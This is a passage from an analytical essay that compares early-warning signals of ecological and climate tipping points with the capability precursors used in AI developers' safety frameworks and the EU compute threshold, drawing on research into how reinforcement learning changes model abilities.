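As λ approaches zero, the adult prey's part in the slow pattern shrinks to zero. The pattern's variance grows roughly as 1/λ, and the predators' variance grows with it. The adults' share of that variance is proportional to λ², so the variance the pattern adds to adult numbers shrinks in proportion to λ. Predator counts would therefore show a growing warning, while adult prey counts would show little or none.

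In the same model, random shocks that hit only adult prey hardly excite the slow pattern near the fold, as long as predators affect the prey only by eating adults. If a new driver mainly disturbed adults, whereas the old one had disturbed juveniles, the early-warning signal could weaken even though stability and resilience fell exactly as before.

In the Atlantic simulation with slowly added fresh water, the trend in variance depended on what was measured. Within a single run, with one driver at one speed, the variance of the circulation's strength fell while the variance of the freshwater transport rose. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* uses a model with two northern regions where water sinks, one of which can shut down while the other keeps working. In this model, the trends in the signals depend so much on the chosen measurement that it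 is hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse is coming. Researchers cannot always choose a better measurement. *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points* (2024) notes that they often lack direct records of all the relevant variables from before human-caused warming began.

Dai and colleagues measured yeast density, a much simpler quantity, under every driver, so their comparison is less vulnerable to this problem than the others. A driver could still have changed the size of the random shocks.

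## What drives AI capability and what its precursors were validated on

AI developers can also reach the same capability by different routes. They can train a larger model on more text, reward a smaller one for succeeding at a chosen kind of task, let a model work longer on each question, or connect it to better tools. The route may affect how much warning evaluators get from a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one.

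### A precursor and its target

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. One target capability in this version is fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The precursor, which Anthropic calls a checkpoint, is the ability to complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours.

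As long as a model fell short of the checkpoint, Anthropic would consider the target ruled out. Once a model reached it, the company would start testing for the target and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly ready.

Ruling out the target requires only that the checkpoint ability appear before the target ability. This order is plausible under any driver, because AI researchers spend hours at a time writing and debugging software, and a model that cannot do this can hardly replace one. The order is not certain, because the checkpoint covers a wide range of software tasks. A model trained intensively on machine learning experiments might do a junior researcher's job and still fail at other kinds of software.

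To give the company time to prepare, the precursor must also appear well before the target ability, and appearing first does not guarantee this. Training aimed at research tasks could shrink the gap to less than the interval between two rounds of testing, while training aimed at routine coding could lengthen it so much that the warning looked like a false alarm.

The operative text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the checkpoint. The company's threshold for automated AI research is now met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but names none.

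### What each driver changes

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers adjust them to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Compute scaling means doing this with more parameters, more text or both. Because the text covers nearly every subject, many abilities tend to improve together.

Meta's Llama 3 models come close to isolating pretraining compute as a driver. Meta released eight text-only versions, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a newsletter post by tmychow, used these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger model, did about as well as the trend predicted, or better. This is evidence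 that performance improves fairly regularly as compute increases, but the trend covers ordinary benchmark scores, not dangerous capabilities.

Targeted reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. Developers give the model tasks, score its attempts, for example by running the code it writes, and adjust its parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Pretraining adjusts the same parameters, but the gains from reinforcement learning should be largest on tasks like those the developers chose to reward. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training, or post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training in "reasoning" models, which work through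 a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance, though it describes the figure as rough and dependent on the benchmark.

Extra computation at the time of use doesn't change a model's parameters, but it lets the model reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success and a reliable check picks out the successes, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller. Still, a user who pays for more computation may find a capability that the model's evaluators did not see.

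Giving a model tools also does not change its parameters. Developers surround the model with software, called scaffolding, that lets it run programs, search for information and keep notes. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training on a smaller set of examples, and outsiders can do it if they obtain the model or have access to a fine-tuning service. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic therefore told its evaluators to account for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

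Developers usually change several of these things at once. Anthropic estimated in the same policy that from 2018 to 2024 the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms contributed the equivalent of another 2.8-fold and post-training improvements, by an informal estimate, another 3-fold. Together these multiply to about 35-fold a year. Multiplying them assumes the three drivers are interchangeable ways of increasing a single quantity, and that kind of assumption failed in yeast.

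### How far the comparison with yeast goes

| Yeast | AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: dilution or sucrose | Pretraining compute or targeted reinforcement learning | Yes. The people in charge can change one without the other |
| Signal: CV or autocorrelation | Precursor score | Partly. Both should change before the event, but a score is not a fluctuation |
| Stability: the recovery rate | No counterpart | No. A precursor score does not measure return from a disturbance |
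| Resilience: the largest survivable loss | Remaining distance to the target capability | Loosely. Both are margins, but nobody has measured a basin of attraction for AI capability |
| Event: collapse at a fold | A model reaches the target capability | Unknown. Capability might rise smoothly through a line that people have drawn |

The most important difference is that AI precursors have no recovery rate to measure. In yeast, recovery has to slow as the population approaches a fold bifurcation, whichever driver is responsible. No comparable theory connects a precursor capability with its target. Unless the target strictly requires the precursor, a model could in principle gain the target capability while its precursor score stayed level. The two scores may also rise at rates that depend entirely on what developers choose to train.

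What does carry over is the logic of the stability–resilience curve. Let p be a model's precursor score, q its performance on the target, and C its pretraining compute. If only C changes, then p = f(C) and q = g(C). As long as p rises steadily with C, an evaluator can eliminate C and read the target from the precursor:

q = g(f⁻¹(p))

Here f⁻¹(p) is the compute at which a pretrained model reaches the score p. The formula describes a single path. Reinforcement learning can move p and q in a different proportion, and then the same precursor score corresponds to a different distance from the target. The warning fails completely if a combined change in the drivers, E, raises the target without raising the precursor:

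∇q · E > 0 and ∇p · E ≤ 0

This has the same structure as the case in which the yeast signal faded as resilience fell. In both, the indicator measures something other than the outcome of concern. Dai and colleagues found that in yeast, the relation between the two changed with the driver. That is a good reason to check how a precursor relates to its target under each driver, but it isn't evidence of how often or how badly AI precursors fail.

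### A legal threshold in units of computation

Some warnings for AI use the driver itself, training compute, as the indicator. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The article also allows the European Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

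Developers can estimate computation before training begins, and a model cannot lower the figure by doing badly on a test. Both are advantages for a rule that only selects which models need closer attention. However, the threshold does not distinguish between different ways of reaching the same total. One contributor to the online discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. The estimate agrees with a common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For the DeepSeek model, with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴.

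DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a reasoning model and Kimi K2 is not, but their pretraining compute is the same distance below the threshold. The legal total includes reinforcement learning, but a model with this much pretraining would reach only 6 × 10²⁴ even if its reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining. If reasoning methods improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would, that model might perform on some tasks like one well above the threshold.

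Critics of the threshold have mostly worried about the opposite error, that it covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. If the threshold were raised, fewer models would need attention, but more of the smaller models that owe their ability to reinforcement learning would be exempt. The Commission could fill that gap by using its power to designate models by their capabilities, if someone notices those capabilities in time.

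### Retesting triggers in effective compute

AI companies have tried a more flexible unit, effective compute, which expresses a model's performance as the pretraining compute that would have produced it. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, effective compute has risen K-fold if performance on the relevant tasks has improved as much as it would from K times the training compute. The conversion uses the trend observed under compute scaling, so the unit is defined in terms of that driver.

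Suppose that ten times the pretraining compute adds 15 points to a model's score on both a coding test and a biology test. Reinforcement learning on code then adds 15 points in coding and 3 in biology. This raises effective compute tenfold for coding but only about 1.6-fold for biology. If the company averages the two increases on a logarithmic scale, it gets an overall rise of 3.98-fold, which understates the gain in coding and overstates the gain in biology.

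That would fall just short of the 4-fold increase at which Anthropic called for a comprehensive assessment, even though coding ability had increased far more. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using a weighted mixture of data such as coding and science, and said the method was an open research question. Anthropic did not specify a logarithmic average, so the example illustrates a risk of combining tests, not a known failure.

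Anthropic added a separate trigger for later improvements, which is reached after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. It used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these methods. But the amount of progress made in six months can vary. At the company's informal estimate of 3-fold a year, six months gives about a 1.7-fold improvement. The reasoning methods that Epoch AI described gave about a 10-fold improvement, or roughly two years of progress at that rate.

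Separate triggers can also miss a combined change. Effective compute could rise almost 4-fold while nearly six months of post-training improvements accumulated, and neither trigger would require an assessment. By Anthropic's estimates, the total gain would be almost 7-fold. The responsible officer could still choose to order an assessment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, had similar triggers. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every 6-fold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since replaced these rules, Google DeepMind most recently in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

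| Framework | Date | Occasion for an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | May 2024 | every 6-fold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 2025 | 4-fold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and similar work |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | before a new frontier model's first external deployment, then after capability gains that could undermine the earlier risk judgement |
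| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |

The newer rules depend less on a particular driver. Google DeepMind now checks for material changes in capability at the end of a post-training run, a sensible time to look for the effects of reinforcement learning. It also tries to include suitable scaffolding and inference-time compute in its dangerous-capability evaluations.

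The check for material changes could still miss targeted training that improved one dangerous skill and little else. It uses general benchmarks along with facts such as the model's size and origin, and the benchmark scores might hardly change in that case. Google DeepMind may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests at this stage, but the framework does not require it to. Running those tests after every large reinforcement learning run would close much of this gap.

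Anthropic's current rule depends even more on judgement, because the company itself decides when a model is "significantly more capable". It was easier to hold a company to a numerical trigger, but only while the number tracked how dangerous models were.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Training compute and capability probably moved in opposite directions between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Earlier whole-numbered GPT generations had each used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives 10²⁷ FLOP as the pretraining compute GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

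In Epoch AI's round-number example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, and the newer methods could match its overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time, the training data or the spare compute for experiments, and that waiting would have put it at a competitive disadvantage.

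The EU threshold would probably have covered both models. The online estimate puts GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times the pretraining compute of the two Chinese models, and even a tenth of that amount exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. But ranking the two OpenAI models by training compute would have put the more capable one second.

A rule that required retesting after a 4-fold or 6-fold rise in raw computation would not have required a test of GPT-5. Effective compute would have reflected the improvement if evaluators had measured it after post-training, but might have missed it if they had measured only during pretraining. A time limit would then have been the fallback. GPT-4.5 came out in late February 2025 and GPT-5 in early August, so a three-month limit would have expired between the releases, but a six-month limit would not. These rules belonged to other companies, and OpenAI was very unlikely to release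 a flagship model untested, so the example shows a weakness in the triggers rather than a lapse by OpenAI.

The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI counted only the final training run, and thinks OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included. It is also unclear whether to count the compute a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one. Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole improvement, either. The forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes GPT-5 as a family of models with a router that sends harder questions to a "thinking" version. Users therefore got more compute on those questions as well as a differently trained model.

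Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Post-training compute would have grown 100-fold while total compute only doubled, so a trigger based on total compute would barely respond. After that, total compute would have to rise quickly for post-training to keep growing at the same pace, and the trigger would start to respond again. It still could not show whether the extra compute had gone into broad pretraining or into a narrow set of rewarded tasks.

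GPT-5 is therefore good evidence against using training compute alone to measure capability, but much weaker evidence about precursors that evaluators test directly. A score on software tasks is closer to an AI researcher's work than training compute is, and its relation to the target may change less when the driver changes.

### How much notice a precursor gives

To validate how far a precursor precedes its target capability, evaluators would need a record of how much progress separated the two in several models that had acquired both. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind reports such a record in these frameworks.

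In 2024, Google DeepMind said it would design early warning tests that it was confident a model would pass while still a 6-fold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a critical capability. It set this as a requirement but gave no measurements showing that any test met it. Anthropic's original 2023 policy also included a 6-fold buffer. Anthropic dropped it in 2024 because, according to the policy's change log, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently.

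Google DeepMind now sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability before the next full assessment. The company may move a threshold if a model reaches it but still seems far from the critical capability, or if faster progress makes the safety margin look too small. Both changes are reasonable, but the framework includes no observed lead between an alert and a critical capability on which to base the new threshold.

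The published leads were thus targets. They were expressed partly in a unit that comes from compute scaling, but they were not validated under it. Dai and colleagues could collapse as many yeast populations as they needed and then examine the signals that preceded each collapse. Evaluators, however, can measure the lead over a dangerous capability only after some model has acquired that capability, unless they first practise on a harmless one.

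## Whether precursors hold when reinforcement learning replaces scale

Harmless abilities are easy to practise on, and researchers have run many experiments with them, mostly on maths problems, code and games. Several of the experiments below measured two abilities, or one ability in two ways, while varying pretraining or adding reinforcement learning. These measurements are enough to check whether the relation between the two scores depends on the driver, although nobody designed the experiments to test an early warning.

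### Pretraining loss as a common scale

Comparing drivers requires a scale that means the same thing under each of them, as resilience in cells per microlitre did for yeast. For language models, one candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text. It is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Developers can lower a model's loss by adding parameters or training text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, varied both. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size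 or the amount of training text. This result supports transfer between the two drivers, parameters and text.

On eight of the 12 sets, which included questions about a given article, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. A score on one of the eight easier sets could therefore have given early warning of improvement on the harder four, and the right alarm level would have been the same for a larger model as for one trained on more text.

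Both drivers are forms of compute scaling, though, and Du and colleagues used one mixture of text and one design for all their models. Pretraining loss fails as a scale for reinforcement learning because developers measure it before that training starts, so it stays the same however much the model's scores improve afterwards.

The loss still helps to predict those later scores. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, because they could train many small models cheaply and check every move. They pretrained models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results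 fitted the equation

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/C₀)

Here R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The functions f and g are fitted to the data. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the later score had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. A smaller check on maths problems, using 14 stages of one language model's pretraining, showed a similar pattern.

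Evaluators therefore need to know both a model's pretraining loss and how much reinforcement learning it has had. These predict a single score, but a precursor's score must also keep a consistent relationship to its target's. If both scores follow equations of this kind, with g roughly constant for each, pretraining changes them in the ratio of the slopes of their f functions, and reinforcement learning changes them in the ratio of their g values. A precursor calibrated under pretraining remains accurate under reinforcement learning only if the two ratios are equal, which the equations do not guarantee.

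Shen and colleagues scored chess models on the same puzzles by success at the first attempt and by success in at least one of 16 attempts. More pretraining raised both scores. Reinforcement learning raised the first substantially, but in all but the smallest models it left the second nearly flat or sometimes slightly lower. Anyone who used the relationship between the scores during pretraining to predict one from the other after reinforcement learning would have been wrong. This is probably the closest parallel to the yeast result, and it weakens the case that precursors transfer from one driver to the other.

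*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) derived a different common scale from many benchmarks. It reduced the scores of many models to three factors that accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised maths and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within a family of models, the factors rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

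That figure describes only the models in the sample, which predated the reasoning models of late 2024. If maths and general knowledge had always improved together, one factor would explain both, but it would fail for the first model trained on maths alone. It is unclear whether three factors would still be enough after reasoning-focused reinforcement learning. Anyone with a good collection of public scores could test this by adding pairs of models from before and after such training.

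### One attempt and many attempts

The two chess scores are examples of pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If the chance of success in each independent attempt at a problem is P, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its problems' pass@k values. With enough attempts, it can detect abilities that a single attempt would almost always miss.

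| Chance of success per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If the pretrained model already has an ability, evaluators can detect it by giving the model many attempts, before reinforcement learning makes it reliable. This test gives no early warning of abilities that reinforcement learning creates.

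The best-known evidence that the ability is present before reinforcement learning comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after this training on maths, code and questions about images. The trained models did better in a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, a 32-billion-parameter original model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

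With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American school maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would hit the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school maths problems, the original model had solved 25 of the hardest problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound argument. The coding results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also argued that the original model would readily have written the trained model's solutions itself, but that analysis used only two problems.

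This work supports testing with many attempts as an early warning for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, though an imprecise one. When the group trained one model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, the original model's pass@256 was more than 40 percentage points above the pass@1 of every trained version. Evaluators who expected a trained version to solve in one attempt everything the original model solved at least once in 256 would have greatly overestimated its performance, at least for that amount of training.

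Testing a model beforehand would also fail as an early warning for some other drivers. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, clearly raised scores at every number of attempts. Earlier tests of the weaker model cannot show what it will learn from the stronger one.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Liu and colleagues took the opposite view in *ProRL* (2025), reporting that reinforcement learning broadens the range of problems a model can solve if training continues for long enough. Later experiments suggest that both results can occur, sometimes in the same model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems. Its pass@1024 fell on the 2024 AIME problems but rose on BoxNet, a type of puzzle it had rarely solved before training.

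*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the losses. The study used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which made eight attempts at each training problem. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts, its chance of success is probably well above 1%, so its pass@256 is already close to 100% and further training on that problem can hardly raise it. But training keeps favouring the most common solutions, which can make solutions to other problems rarer. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

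During the same training, the model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. It stopped solving a larger number of others, so the overall score hid the gains. When the researchers trained the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. They then developed a method that concentrates training on such problems.

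| Training and test | One attempt, before → after | Many attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, standard method, MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (k = 256) |
| Chen and colleagues, standard method, AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (k = 256) |
| Chen and colleagues, new method, AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% (k = 256) |
| Cheng and colleagues, maths training, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% (k = 1,024) |

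AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop under the standard method amounts to two problems and the rise under the new method to three. Failing all 256 attempts also doesn't prove that a model couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time. Some of the "new" solutions may therefore be ones the model could already find, but only rarely.

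Cheng and colleagues looked for new solutions more directly by classifying the strategy behind each answer. They collected 16 answers from the original model and 16 from the trained one for each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that those strategies were new, because a strategy the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

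They also built a mathematical model in which reinforcement learning never invents a strategy and only changes how often the model picks each one. In the limiting case, training keeps the strategies that the training problems favour most and drops the rest, while the survivors keep their original proportions. If S is the set of surviving strategies and M is the set that works on a new problem, the chance of choosing one that works becomes

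(original probability of strategies in both S and M) / (original probability of S)

Suppose a model uses strategy A 70% of the time, B 28% and C 2%, and only C solves the target problem. If training leaves only B and C, in their original proportions, the success rate rises from 2% to 0.02/0.30, or about 7%. If it leaves only A and B, the success rate falls to zero. The same pretrained model, with the same score before training, can gain or lose the target ability depending on the training data. The mathematical model explains how scores over many attempts can rise without new strategies, but it can't show whether training produces new ones, because it assumes a fixed list.

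Other recent results are mixed. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard reinforcement learning lost 6.3% of the problems that the original model could solve and gained 5.4%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes a model's final choice of output but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families, but the models received a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems, so the new solutions may have come from the teacher.

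The effects are easier to see in chess, where Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, they found that it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices. It also strengthened wrong moves. Sharpening the model's original preferences by the same amount everywhere fitted the changes only moderately well.

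The disagreement partly depends on what counts as a new ability. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so even a test with 1,024 attempts would almost certainly show no successes. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 36% of the time. It could already do each step some of the time, but before training it had almost no chance of finishing the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build chains of reasoning that were absent before.

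Testing with many attempts would have given evaluators early warning on BoxNet. The original Qwen model solved only 3.8% of the puzzles on the first try but 34% within 1,024 attempts, which was a clear sign of the ability. For the 20-step task, evaluators would have had to test the steps separately, because repeating the whole task would not have given them warning. Many-attempt tests are therefore most trustworthy for short tasks with an automatic check, and much less so for long projects, which include many of the dangerous capabilities that AI companies worry about.

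### Predicting how much a model will gain

Two models can have similar scores before reinforcement learning and very different scores after it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, trained on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both models started at a similar low level. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen was right about 60% of the time and Llama about 30%, so the starting scores did not predict which model would improve more.

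The researchers found that the models' habits before training were a better predictor. Qwen checked its intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama. To test whether these habits caused the difference, they fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed them and then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama did as well as Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked equally well, while empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%.

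These controls are strong evidence that the habits mattered, though only for two small models and one number game. They support the idea that a precursor can carry over to reinforcement learning if it measures how a model works rather than how often it succeeds. But a developer could teach a model the habits with a short round of fine-tuning, so their absence would be reassuring only until someone did. Scale alone did not reliably produce the habits either, since Gandhi and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of them overall but still seldom backtracked.

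Once reinforcement learning is under way, its early results can predict its later ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling it approaches, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the paper's largest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

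That is useful for forecasting a capability that developers are training directly. However, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and the ceiling depended on the training method. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings. A forecast made with one method can therefore be quite wrong for another, even when both use reinforcement learning on the same problems.

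A precursor would often have to be used to forecast abilities outside the training set, where forecasts are less dependable. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Predictions held up well on maths, the subject of the training, but were less reliable on coding and planning. The team also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two often fitted the early data almost equally well, so nobody could have chosen the better one from that data alone. Later, the maths-only run followed the line more closely, while the run that also included code levelled off, and the line overestimated its scores.

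### Sudden learning after long failure

Khatri and colleagues left out roughly the first 1,500 hours of each run because this made the fits more stable. Those hours can matter most for early warning. If a model never succeeds, a common form of reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, and the differences are all zero when every reward is zero.

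A small model of learning shows what happens when success is rare but possible. Let a single adjustable number θ set the probability of success, P = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and let training change θ in the direction that raises P fastest. Then θ grows at the rate P(1 − P), and

dP/dt = P²(1 − P)²

If P, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, starts at 0.1%, it stays below 1% for 89% of the time it takes to reach 50%. The pass@1 score would therefore look almost flat and then rise suddenly. But pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, would reach 50% when P was only 0.27%, with over a third of the training time left. Real training differs in important ways, since problems share parameters and many algorithms amplify rare successes. Still, the example shows how testing with many attempts can reveal progress while pass@1 looks flat.

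Real models show this pattern too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes long periods with little reward followed by an abrupt jump in success. The jump occurred in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model, on tasks ranging from artificial programming puzzles to simulations of bouncing balls. In one run, performance later collapsed as training continued. An evaluator who tested only at intervals could see the score rise from near zero to near the maximum between two tests.

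Performance on easier versions of a task may give early warning of a sudden improvement on harder ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of short and long problems. In its theory, the model masters the short problems first. If the next problems are much longer, performance on them stays flat for a long time before the model masters them too. This supports the assumption behind precursors that easier abilities come first.

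According to the theory, training on the short problems keeps improving the model's internal features even after the model solves nearly all of them. The precursor score would then stay close to 100% while the model gets closer to the harder ability. The score would already have given a warning, but it would give no further information about how much time was left. A series of tasks with small steps in difficulty would probably help more than one easy task and one hard one.

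The mix of training problems can determine whether the jump occurs. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), several methods meant to overcome a lack of reward all failed on a task the model never solved. Adding easier problems to the training data got learning started without any change to the algorithm. Two developers could therefore start with the same model and the same precursor scores, and only the one who included easier problems would get the target ability. Precursor scores would need to be reported along with information about the training data.

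Evaluators shouldn't treat zero successes as proof that reinforcement learning will fail. The method that Chen and colleagues used penalises every wrong answer by a fixed amount, so even when a model never solves a problem, it can learn something by moving away from its usual mistakes.

### How far narrow training spreads

If developers train a target capability but not its precursor, the precursor can serve as a warning only if some of the improvement spreads to it. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on maths improved coding and vice versa, but that neither improved reasoning that depends heavily on knowledge. The researchers attribute this to how similar the reasoning patterns are. A coding precursor might therefore respond to training on maths, while one based on expert knowledge might not.

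Even similar tasks can respond differently in different models. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Google's Gemma the same reinforcement learning on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not everything else. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, one training mixture raised the share solved in 1,024 attempts and the other lowered it. This is the strongest evidence here against assuming that a precursor relation measured under reinforcement learning in one model will hold in another model with the same training, or in the same model with slightly different training.

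The declines are a more serious problem for early warning than flat scores would be, because a model appears to be getting safer if its precursor score falls while the target capability rises. Nobody has shown this for a dangerous capability, but the maths experiments show that one ability can fall while another rises. The risk may be greater when developers train a model to imitate example solutions. After such training on maths, Gemma got worse at every non-maths task that Cheng and colleagues tested.

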